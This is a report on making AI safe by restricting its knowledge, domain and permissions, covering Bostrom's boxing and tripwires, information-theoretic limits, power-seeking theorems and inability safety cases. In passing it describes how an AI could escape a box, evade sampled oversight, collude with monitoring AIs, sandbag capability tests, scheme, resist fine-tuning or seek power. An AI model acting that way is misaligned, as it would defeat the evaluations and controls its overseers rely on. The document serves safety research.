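# Making AI safe by restricting its knowledge, domain and permissions

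## Limiting what an AI can do instead of shaping what it wants

Capability restriction is any measure meant to make an AI system safe by limiting what it can do. For example, a language model that never learned virology cannot give useful advice on making a virus spread more easily between people. This is true whether the model is benevolent or hostile, and whether the user is a terrorist or a vaccine researcher.

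People who favour such measures claim that they are motivation-agnostic, meaning they keep a system safe whatever goals it has. Much of the better-known work on AI alignment instead tries to give a system goals or habits that keep it from doing harm even when it could. The vaccine researcher in the example shows a drawback of restricting knowledge. Virology is dual-use, meaning it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, and a model without it can't help with either.

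### Bostrom's division

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He starts from a standard problem in economics, that someone who hires an agent, say to find a house, cannot see everything the agent does, and the agent may care more about the fee than about the house. A developer has much the same problem with an advanced AI system, which Bostrom calls the control problem. He sorts the possible answers into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which tries to give it goals that make it harmless or helpful. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), describes capability control as making the system unable to threaten people "whatever its motivations might be". This is the strongest form of the claim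 that capability control works regardless of what the system wants, and not all of Bostrom's own methods meet that standard.

Bostrom lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing means putting the system in "an environment in which it is unable to cause harm". Danaher explains in a companion piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the box can be physical or informational. A physically boxed system has no robotic arms, and it may need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, because it could perhaps transmit signals by moving electrons around inside its processor. An informational box limits the system's communication with the outside world. At the extreme, the system can only answer yes or no through a teletype. Bostrom doubts that any box is perfect, because somebody has to read the output and could be manipulated by it.

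Incentive methods arrange an AI's surroundings so that it gains by cooperating. Bostrom's most detailed example is an AI that values only cryptographic reward tokens, strings of numbers that its developers store securely and can destroy. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the utility it could ever have, the next gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. If cooperation carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the utility still available. If defection carries at least a 2% risk, and losing the token ends the supply, defecting is worth at most 0.98, even if an AI that gets the next token also gets every later one. The difference is tiny, but an AI that strictly maximises utility would cooperate every time.

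Rewarding an AI with tokens does not change its abilities, and it works only if the AI wants tokens. Danaher finds it confusing to call incentive methods "capability control" because they seem to overlap with motivation selection. He has a point, since anyone who relies on an incentive has to know what the system wants, which means this form of capability control is not motivation-agnostic.

Stunting weakens the system itself by giving it slow hardware, little memory or limited data. Bostrom sees a dilemma, because too much stunting leaves just another piece of dumb software and too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicap. One variant limits the data to a narrow domain, such as facts about peptide chemistry, but Bostrom suspects that a capable enough goal-directed system (one that chooses actions for the outcomes it expects from them) could infer much that is missing from the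 data.

Tripwires, the last of the four, are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown. Developers might watch for attempts to breach the box, a sudden jump in some ability, or suspicious changes in the system's internal processing. A tripwire doesn't limit the system until it fires. Bostrom worries that a team whose project keeps stopping will lose patience with its tripwires.

Under motivation selection, a developer could write rules for the system directly, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The developer could also give it a procedure for working out good values, or start from a mind with decent motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent. Bostrom's remaining method, domesticity, gives the system goals that keep it to small-scale action in a narrow context. It differs from a restriction on domain because the system might be perfectly able to act elsewhere but not want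 to. The standard example is the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had analysed in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). An oracle usually combines the two approaches, since it has a modest goal and is also kept in a box. If it turns out to be safe, it may be hard to tell which of the two is responsible.

### Knowledge, domain and affordances

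For the systems that developers build today, the restrictions worth separating are those on knowledge, on domain and on affordances.

A restriction on knowledge removes a hazardous subject from an otherwise general system. A model without virology, for example, can still write a sonnet or debug a program. To restrict the domain, the developer trains the system on one subject, such as peptide chemistry, and leaves out nearly everything else. In Bostrom's scheme, both are stunting by data. A developer who restricts knowledge has to list what is dangerous, and any hazard they forget stays in the system. Restricting the domain requires a list of what the task needs instead, so the system isn't taught anything the developer forgets to include.

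Affordances are the tools, permissions, channels and resources through which a system can act. A coding assistant that can read one folder, but cannot send email or reach the internet, has few of them. Limiting affordances in this way is the everyday form of boxing. It follows an older rule from security engineering called least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task requires.

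The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment. Restrictions on knowledge and domain change the capabilities, while restrictions on affordances, such as permissions, change the environment, mainly the local one in which a developer runs the system. Every copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge, but a restriction on permissions applies only on the server where it was set, and an administrator can undo it in a minute without retraining the model.

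### Why the approach appeals

If a system's cognition is quite unlike a human's, its developers will find it hard to tell what its goals are. Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence, because a system with bad goals and some understanding of its situation would also behave well while being watched. Examining its internals is hard too, because current machine-learning models are largely opaque even to the people who build them.

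In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith describes motivation selection as controlling an AI's motivations well enough to prevent harmful behaviour even when the AI could succeed in causing harm. Developers cannot safely test this directly. They have to train the system in situations where it could not seize power if it tried, then hope that the motives they instilled carry over, without a single serious mistake, to a situation where it could.

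If restricting an AI's options succeeds completely, preventing takeover no longer depends on the AI's motives. Carlsmith's earlier essay *Option control* considers an AI with no option that has more than a trivial chance of leading to takeover. For such an AI, he writes, motivation control "becomes irrelevant to avoiding takeover". He adds that motivation control still matters for other aims, and that the problem of getting useful work out of the system remains unsolved.

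It's an attractive argument, and I think its weak spot is easy to miss.

A developer who limits what a system can do no longer has to know what it wants, but does have to know what it is capable of. Opacity makes both hard to determine, and Carlsmith lists it as an obstacle to restricting a system's options as well as to shaping its motives. The system's goals can also still matter, because a system that wanted to hide an ability could practise sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. The developer would then be basing restrictions on false measurements.

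Developers also cannot keep a superintelligence in the full sense ignorant of virology, because by definition it outperforms people at every cognitive task. Carlsmith concludes that capability restriction is of limited use for such systems and matters most for weaker, narrower or less agentic ones. Developers have so far applied it only to systems of the latter kind.

### Where a language model's knowledge sits

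A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a large body of data, mostly text from websites, books and computer code. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%.

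A language model learns virology as a by-product of learning to predict text. Knowing something about viruses helps it predict the next word of a virology paper, so training on such papers pushes its weights toward encoding that knowledge. The knowledge is spread across weights that the model also uses for grammar, chemistry and much else, which is why a developer cannot simply find the virology and delete it.

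Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It can add knowledge, but often it mainly changes which of the model's existing abilities show up in its answers, and how.

A model can draw on its context (the text in front of it) and its tools as well as its weights to answer a question. If a user pastes in a chapter of a virology textbook, the model can use it for the rest of the conversation without any change to its weights. With a search engine, a model can look up what it never learned, and by running programs it can compute what it could not work out unaided.

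Each kind of restriction leaves another route to the restricted knowledge. Pretraining filtering removes selected material from the data before or during pretraining, so the model never learns from it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses, or appears to lose, selected knowledge. Both act on the model's weights, and neither stops a user from pasting a chapter of a virology textbook into the prompt. Removing the model's access to a search engine closes one route to that textbook but doesn't remove any virology already in its weights.

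### Inability and refusal

If a user asks three models for help with a dangerous virus and gets none, the models may look much alike to the user but differ in how they work. The first never learned the subject. The second has learned it well, but its developer fine-tuned it on examples of declining such requests, which is called refusal training. The third writes a full answer, but an output classifier, a separate program that checks the text for hazardous content, blocks it before the user sees it.

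Only the model that never learned virology lacks the ability. Refusal training teaches a disposition, so it is closer to motivation selection than to capability control, and a user who finds an unusual wording may get past it. An output classifier is closer to boxing. It can restrict the whole system, whatever the model is disposed to write, but only while it stays in place, and someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. Refusals and classifiers can still be useful, but a safety claim based on them depends on a disposition or a barrier, and evidence that a model refuses doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

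To tell the cases apart, evaluators use elicitation, which means getting a model to show the abilities it has through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The need for it is clearest with a model fresh from pretraining, which may respond to a question with four more questions because lists of questions are common in its data. The same model may give the answer if the question is presented as part of a textbook page with a worked answer to follow. A correct answer shows that the model has the ability, unless it was a lucky guess, but a wrong answer may only mean that the evaluator asked badly. Anyone making an inability argument, a structured argument that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question, has to account for this difference.

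Inability is also a matter of degree. When people in this field say a model cannot do something, they nearly always mean that it cannot do it with a given amount of help and effort. A model that knows no virology could learn some if somebody fine-tuned it on the right papers. A developer can only hope for tamper resistance, which is measured by how much further training it takes to restore a removed ability.

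### Confidence and cost

It is hard to be confident about the limits of a system that generalises in unfamiliar ways. Someone who has never opened a virology book probably knows little virology, and people can judge this because they have long experience with human ignorance. They have much less experience with language models, which may connect subjects that are not usually taught together. The boundaries of a subject are also open to dispute. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter proposed keeping an AI ignorant of taboo topics that included weapons, genetics and structured programming languages. Another replied that the programming ban might be impossible, since understanding structure is probably an integral part of general intelligence. If that is right, some dangerous abilities cannot be cleanly separated from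 general intelligence.

Restrictions can also make an AI less useful. Danaher notes that a physical box has this effect, and that some sponsors and developers may not accept the loss. The reading-group post adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires may do little more than stall a powerful system, which a less careful developer's unrestricted system may then overtake. The post also allows that this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted AI might prove almost as useful as an unrestricted one that shared its developers' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

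It is hard to increase confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability without making the model less useful. To be safer, a developer who is unsure where virology ends can also remove knowledge of immunology and much of molecular biology, but the model then loses much of what a biologist would have wanted it for.

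## Theory: whether a limit on abilities holds against a system with goals

People who call capability restriction motivation-agnostic seldom attach a probability to the claim, which makes it hard to tell whether a given restriction meets it. A more precise version, in this report's words rather than any proponent's, is that a restriction is motivation-agnostic to degree *e* if, for every goal the system might have, the probability of harm under the restriction is at most *e*. If *e* is 0.001, the chance of harm is at most one in a thousand whether the system wants to cure a disease, collect stamps or start an epidemic.

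A bound that must hold for every goal is much more demanding than a low overall risk. Suppose a developer thinks a system is 99% likely to be harmless and 1% likely to be hostile, and that a hostile system would succeed half the time. The overall probability of harm is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, but the restriction is motivation-agnostic only to degree 0.5, because the bound has to hold for the hostile goal too. Motivation selection is meant to reduce the 1%, and capability restriction is meant to reduce the 50%. A developer who offers the 0.005 as evidence for the restriction is therefore relying mostly on a belief that the system is harmless.

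A system might have the goal of causing the harm in question. For a system that plans competently, *e* is therefore the rate at which it would succeed if it tried as hard as it could. This makes *e* a measure of ability rather than motive, but it can't be estimated without specifying the period, the tools and the people involved. A model that never learned virology may have a tiny *e* over one conversation with no internet connection, but its *e* could be far higher over a month with a web browser and a credulous laboratory technician.

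### Abilities that change while the system runs

Two copies of that model, each with a search engine, could start with the same abilities but different goals. One has the goal of writing sonnets, and the other has the goal of starting an epidemic. The first looks up rhymes and the second looks up virology papers. After an hour of reading, they can do different things, even though their weights haven't changed. Their abilities now depend on their goals, because their goals determined what they looked up. The restriction was meant to prevent this.

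A bound on harm has to cover every state the system could reach, under any goal, before someone switches it off. Initial tests of its abilities aren't enough, even if the system doesn't deliberately underperform on them. Watching a copy that has no reason to learn virology isn't enough either, because that won't show how quickly a motivated copy would learn it.

Reading is the least drastic way for a system to gain an ability. A system with a bank account could pay someone who already knows virology. Another could ask an administrator for wider permissions and give a plausible reason. Both methods would leave the developer's original restriction on the system's knowledge intact.

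The AI may also start out more capable than the developer thinks. Carlsmith shares Bostrom's suspicion that an AI may infer withheld facts from other data, and adds that it may generalise from its other abilities. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens. In theory, though, removing every virology paper from the training data shows only that the model did not learn virology from those papers.

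### Options and superhuman strategies

In an essay on AIs that might seize power, Carlsmith counts both local surroundings, such as a laboratory's servers, and the rest of the world as part of an AI's environment. Better security at the laboratory makes it harder for an AI to copy itself to outside computers, and better international coordination limits the damage if it does. The wider world also affects restrictions on knowledge, because it can supply knowledge the model lacks.

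The main obstacle in Carlsmith's account is that an advanced AI might use superhuman strategies. Some would be plans that people could not have thought of, and so could not block in advance. Others would be plans that people could not recognise as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out, so a human monitor would let them through. Carlsmith thinks this is the central reason writers on alignment have traditionally distrusted boxing.

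An attacker may not need to be cleverer than the defender. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one guarding a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The guard could think of any one method the thief might use, but there are far too many to block them all. A developer who restricts knowledge by listing hazardous subjects faces much the same problem.

Oversight may not solve this, because checking every action can be expensive, even though a monitor only has to recognise a bad action when it happens. If an AI needs five bad actions to escape and its overseers check one action in a thousand at random, the chance that they check none of the five is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. If it needs a thousand bad actions, the chance that they check at least one is about 63%. Even then, the check may come too late, since an AI that takes all thousand actions in a few minutes could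 escape before a human reviewer arrives the next morning.

Keeping a full superintelligence ignorant is impossible by definition, but Carlsmith says a restricted environment could in principle contain one. He expects this to require superhuman help to find gaps in the restrictions and watch for attempts to exploit them. He calls the situation "extremely dicey" if that help comes from AIs that might collude with the one they are guarding. He is more hopeful about weaker systems, whose strategies people have a better chance of foreseeing or detecting. However, their abilities are likely to be uneven, so a system that is mediocre at most things could still find a strategy no human would notice.

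Carlsmith also values restrictions that only partly succeed, because an AI has less reason to try something it is less likely to get away with. This reasoning is sensible but not motivation-agnostic. Suppose a restriction cuts a hostile system's chance of success from 90% to 10%. It is then motivation-agnostic to degree 0.1. Any further safety depends on the system's dislike of failure, and a system with nothing to lose would try anyway.

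### Why many goals might favour knowledge and resources

How often a system would push against its limits depends partly on whether an argument called instrumental convergence is right. The argument, which Bostrom helped to make well known, is that some things are useful for almost any final goal, including resources, self-improvement and staying in operation. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power. If the argument is right, a system with no hostile aim could still work against a restriction because the restriction keeps it from getting something useful for its goal.

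Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines both the informal argument and an attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues to prove something like it in 2021. Turner's group used a Markov decision problem, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. They defined the power of a state *s* as

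Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V*(*s*) is the value of acting as well as possible from *s* onward, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well later across those possible rewards.

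Turner and colleagues proved that a state offering more possible futures tends to have more power. More exactly, if one state offers every future that another does, after some relabelling, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states give the first state more power as give the second more. A second theorem extends this to actions, so an agent usually does best to keep its options open.

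In a toy case that shows how the counting works, an agent can either shut down permanently or go through a door to one of two other states, where it can stay permanently. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers the door in the other four. With nine states behind the door, it would prefer the door in 90% of the possible assignments.

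Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish enough to support worries about catastrophe. Power would help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

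He also objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and that the step from there to seizing resources from everyone else is a conjecture. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If twenty such states replaced shutdown in the toy case, with two states still behind the door, Dreamland would be best in ten arrangements out of eleven. He concludes that either the danger has an easy technical fix or counting arrangements is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

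His last objection, that training does not assign rewards at random, seems to me the most serious. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and the fact that the reverse assignment exists does not mean he could easily have had it. He adds that another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, reaches a related conclusion, that showing agents will seek power in a problematic way requires more substantial assumptions about what they are like.

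Thorstad's own evidence about language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model can recognise the right thing to say, but we can infer little from it about what a system would do during a long task with real tools.

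This dispute has limited bearing on capability restriction. A motivation-agnostic bound has to hold for every goal, including rare ones, so showing that dangerous goals are unlikely does not show that the bound holds. If Thorstad is right, the world is safer because fewer systems will have a motive to test their limits, but the limits themselves are no stronger.

An AI system can also undo a restriction on its knowledge without being power-hungry. For example, a research assistant that is asked why patients on a hospital ward keep falling ill has an ordinary reason to read about viruses. Thorstad criticizes claims about catastrophe, but he grants that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. A similarly modest tendency to seek information could be enough for an AI system to bring a removed subject back into its context.

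### What a system cannot do without information

Some limits hold however clever a system is. If a lock's owner chose one of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations at random, a system with a single guess opens it with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the system knows ten of the combination's twenty binary digits, 2¹⁰ (1,024) possibilities remain and the probability rises to 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Thinking harder would not help, because nothing else the system knows gives it information about the missing digits.

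With unlimited tries, and a lock that shows whether each guess is right, the system is certain to succeed without knowing anything in advance, because it can try every combination in order. At one guess a second, this would take at most about twelve days. The first wrong guess yields only about 1.4 millionths of a bit of information, but the wrong guesses add up to all twenty bits by the time one combination is left. A badly made lock that clicks at each correct binary digit would open after about twenty tries.

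A more general limit comes from physics. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), studied how far a controller, such as a thermostat, can reduce uncertainty about the system it acts on. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible state. The entropy of the lock's combination is 20 bits, and that of a fair coin is 1 bit. Their main theorem is

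ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

ΔH(open) is the most entropy a controller can remove by open-loop control, which means acting without measuring the system. ΔH(closed) is what it can remove if it measures the system first. I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the controller's state C carries about the system's state X. Each bit the controller gathers about the system therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than ΔH(open).

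Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a single bit that may be 0 or 1 and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. If both values are equally likely, flipping the bit without looking achieves nothing, because its value is just as uncertain as before. A controller that looks first can flip the bit only when it is 1, so the bit always ends up as 0. This controller has gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of entropy, which is the maximum.

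The other example is a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties grow at each step. If the range of possible values doubles each time, a controller restricted to actions of this kind needs at least one new bit of information per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing. Without its sensor, it loses control, however accurate its initial information about the system was.

The proof assumes nothing about how the controller works, so the limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a thermostat. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, rearranges the inequality to give the least information a controller must gather to achieve a given result, ΔH(closed) − ΔH(open). This suggests that a developer could make an AI safe by working out how much information about the world a harmful act requires, then keeping the information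 available to the system below that amount. The developer would have to count both what the system learned in training and everything that reaches it while it runs.

The idea is appealing because nobody has to know what the system is thinking. But the theorem is about entropy, not harm. A program that sets every bit on a disk to zero removes all uncertainty about the contents without having any information about them. All of that reduction in entropy belongs to the open-loop term, which is determined by the physics of the available actions rather than by the theorem. Smashing the disk with a hammer increases disorder, so a limit on reducing entropy doesn't prevent it.

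### The password counterexample

A small amount of information may give a system a large amount of influence. Alignment researcher John Wentworth asked on the forum LessWrong whether observing some number of bits could add at most that many bits of control over an outcome. He concluded that it could add far more, and his counterexample works like a password.

Suppose a machine will carry out any million-bit instruction that comes with the right 20-bit code. A system that has one guess at the code gets an average of 1,000,000 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.95, bits of instruction through. Knowing the code raises this to the full million, so 20 bits of knowledge add nearly a million bits of control.

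This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measured how much uncertainty a controller can remove, whereas Wentworth asked how many different outcomes a system can bring about at will. Wentworth's question is often more relevant to safety. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a 2023 LessWrong post that was meant to refute his answer but largely accepts it, gives the examples of a bank password, the combination to a safe and the codes for nuclear weapons.

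The post's partial reply is that a password has a large effect only if the world already contains the lock and the machinery behind it, and if whoever holds the password knows how they work. To count that background knowledge, the post models the world as a string of bits governed by simple rules. In one version, each rule compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others. Writing down such a rule takes four addresses. In a world of 1,024 bits, each address takes 10 bits, so by this count a system needs 40 bits of knowledge about the rules for every bit it moves, and its knowledge always exceeds its control.

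Regular rules, however, take far fewer bits to describe. Describing how to swap 500 bits one by one would take 20,000 bits. The instruction "if these two match, swap this whole block with that one" takes only the four addresses and the length of the block, about 49 bits. According to the post, real laws of nature are regular in this way, which is how people can do so much with so little information. A scientific education consists largely of such compressed rules, and a general-purpose model learns many of them.

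Another reply is that a password is useful only to a system that can then collect more information or give further commands. This is true of a password that opens a library, but one short command can also make a bank transfer or launch a missile, because other people have already built the machinery. In those cases a harmful act requires little information, so the developer has to keep the system away from the machinery. That is a restriction on affordances, and its success depends on how well the permissions are enforced.

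Counting bits also leaves out what the bits are about. A language model's weights hold far more than twenty bits, but perhaps none of them are about a particular lock. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between what is in the system and whatever the harmful act depends on. If a lock's combination is random and stays secret, the developer can be sure that this quantity is zero. But virology is connected with chemistry, medicine and the rest of biology, so a model trained on those subjects already has some information about viruses, and nobody knows how to measure how much.

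### What the bound has to assume

The one-in-a-million guarantee for the lock depends first on the number of guesses. A developer may allow each copy of a model only one guess, but popular models run in many copies. If a million copies each guessed once at random, the chance that at least one opened the lock would be about 61%. If they could agree to try different combinations, the chance would be about 95%. A bound on harm therefore has to count interactions across all copies, and it means little without a cap on the total.

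The bound also assumes that no new information arrives. Cutting off new information gives more protection when the relevant part of the world changes quickly. In the LessWrong post's toy world, a system that does not know all the rules gradually loses track of the bits it knew. If it starts with *n*₀ known bits in a world of N, and a fraction *u* of the rules is unknown, about *n*₀ × exp(−*ut*/N) remain known after *t* steps. With 1,024 bits and a tenth of the rules unknown, half the knowledge is gone after roughly 7,100 steps. Knowledge of passwords, share prices and the positions of guards goes out of date in a similar way. But the biology of an existing virus changes slowly by comparison, so a model that knows how to culture one will still know how after it is disconnected from the internet.

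Even if a system gets no new inputs, a limit on its abilities holds only if the system is static, meaning that what it does now cannot make it more able later. Fixed weights help, but they are not enough if the system keeps notes, writes programs it can run again or has any other form of memory. A user can also break this condition by saving the answers from one conversation and pasting them into the next, which gives the system the memory that the developer left out.

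If interaction is bounded, nothing new comes in, and the system cannot improve itself, then its goals can affect only how it uses the abilities and options it started with. An evaluator who could measure those correctly would have a bound that held whatever the system's goals were. A model that answers a single question from fixed weights, with no tools or memory, nearly meets these conditions. An agent that works for several days with a web browser and a folder of its own notes meets none of them, so a low *e* measured on the first would be very little evidence about the second, even if their weights were identical.

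## Capability tests: how evaluators argue that a system cannot do something

Before testing what a system can do, an evaluator has to decide what counts as being able to do something. Since early in the twentieth century, many philosophers have held that a person being able to do something means that they would do it if they tried. A swimmer asleep in bed can still swim, because she would swim if she tried. The same analysis suits language models, in that a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task when it tries. The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the available tools and the method for choosing each token from the model's probabilities.

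A model can "try" to multiply in this sense, even without a will, if multiplication is the best explanation of its output. An evaluator can check this by changing the question. If a model that says 12 times 7 is 84 is multiplying, its answer should change when the evaluator replaces 12 with 13, and stay the same when "times" becomes "multiplied by". A model instructed to answer 84 to everything also gets the original question right, but its answer doesn't depend on the numbers. Another model might answer 82 for 12 times 7 and 89 for 13 times 7. Both answers are wrong, but they depend on the numbers in roughly the right way, so the model seems to be trying to multiply, but doing it poorly.

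The wrong answers may not come from a genuine attempt. Both are exactly two too low, and a model that multiplies perfectly could produce them by subtracting two to look incompetent. An evaluator would soon notice an error that simple, but could easily miss a subtler one. Tests of this kind can distinguish an attempt from a refusal or a random answer, but they are much worse at distinguishing a failed attempt from an imitation of one.

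A restriction may work whatever the system wants, but the evidence that it works is usually a series of tests that the system failed. Failing a test shows inability only if the system was trying to pass, so an evaluator making a motivation-agnostic safety claim still needs some view of the system's motives.

The words "some set of conditions" also make inability hard to prove, because an evaluator has to rule out every prompt, tool and setting that a user might find.

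### The inability argument, premise by premise

Developers can present evidence of inability in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to show that it is safe enough.

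*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) breaks the inability argument into six premises. The argument's conclusion is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if its developer removed every restriction and released it for anyone to modify.

The argument starts with a red team, which plays the attacker and lists ways that users or the system itself could cause the catastrophe. For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a bioweapon, or a system might earn money online and copy itself until it controlled a large amount of resources.

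Trying these strategies would be dangerous, so the red team designs safe "proxy tasks" to stand in for them. One proxy for the terrorist's strategy is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. One for the self-copying system's strategy is using a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. The premise is that a system that fails the proxy could not carry out the real strategy. This holds only if the proxy tests something the strategy requires. A quiz may not do so if a user can look up the answers elsewhere and needs the model only for practical advice.

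The system must then fail the proxy tasks even after evaluators have fine-tuned it to do them. Members of the red team can do the tasks themselves and train the system on records of their work. This is a better test than prompting because it can bring out an ability that the evaluators' prompts missed or that the system was hiding. Clymer and colleagues prefer this training to reinforcement learning, which rewards successes the system finds for itself. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of inability, because the method doesn't directly encourage the system to explore intelligently.

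The argument also assumes that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the system had it. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, which has little support. Clymer and colleagues describe several ways it could be false. The system might be able to do the task by a different method from the one in the demonstrations, or the demonstrations might be too few or too similar. The training procedure might fail to find a good solution. A sufficiently advanced system might resist the training to keep its abilities hidden. Researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning is reliable, and without this assumption, failure after fine-tuning is no stronger evidence of inability than failure on any other test.

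The argument also assumes that the system will not gain the ability later. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that continues to train on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out steps it was missing. Developers can keep testing a system after release and withdraw it if necessary, but withdrawal works only if nobody else has a copy of the weights.

Finally, the red team has to be about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. It will certainly miss some, especially those that depend on better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan, use tools and check its work. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety. If a system fails at even a much easier version of a cyberattack, a modest improvement in scaffolding probably won't make it dangerous.

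They rate the argument as strong when the margin is wide, and give GPT-2, an early and very limited OpenAI model, as an example of a safe system. They rate it as weak for very capable systems, because one that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

### A template for cyberattacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) develop the argument for cyber risk alone. Several of them were at the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They start with the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test result to support it.

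For one of the narrower claims, the developer has to show that the model would not make a technical novice who wants to attack critical national infrastructure as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Software can mark these automatically by checking whether the player found the string. To decide what score would be worrying, evaluators need to know how well novices and apprentices do with only an internet search.

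The template also lists what could undermine each claim. For instance, developers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that their model does badly, and governments keep some methods of attack secret. A hostile state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities and get much better results from fine-tuning than the evaluators did. For entirely new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release, which Goemans and colleagues admit may be too slow.

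Goemans and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways for a test to understate an ability. Evaluators may not try hard enough to elicit it, or the model may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming. The template assumes, without providing evidence, that these are the only two important ways. Goemans and colleagues thought that the leading models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. However, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) already cited an experiment in which a model strategically pretended to be less capable than it was.

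Scheming, as Balesni and colleagues use the word, means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They write the risk as a product:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme).

A developer who argues that the last factor is small is making a motivation-agnostic argument, because this factor already assumes the system is scheming. But developers estimate it with capability tests, which a scheming system would have a reason to fail. They can trust those tests more if they also have evidence that the system cannot scheme. However, a system that is already good at sandbagging could sandbag the test for scheming too, so this evidence is most convincing for systems that are clearly too weak to plan a deception.

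### When a model crosses a threshold

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue first that weak systems are unable to cause harm, and later that monitoring and other restrictions would stop more capable systems from causing it, which is called a control argument. By 2026, developers had judged some of their own models to be past a danger threshold. For those models, an inability argument no longer works for the hazard that the threshold covers, but it may still work for others. For example, a developer might rely on safeguards for cyberattacks while arguing that the same model cannot help to build a nuclear weapon.

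An argument that a model remains below a threshold needs an expiry date. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer adds a buffer to the model's measured abilities. The buffer covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, as well as additional training that uses over 10% of the computing power spent on pretraining. Once actual improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

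In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) want developers to update safety cases continually with new results from testing and monitoring. An aircraft's designers specify what it should do before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. Lee and colleagues also point out that a supplier may update its model without telling the organisations that build products on it, which makes tests of the old version poor evidence about the new one.

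### What 300 failures show

Suppose a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

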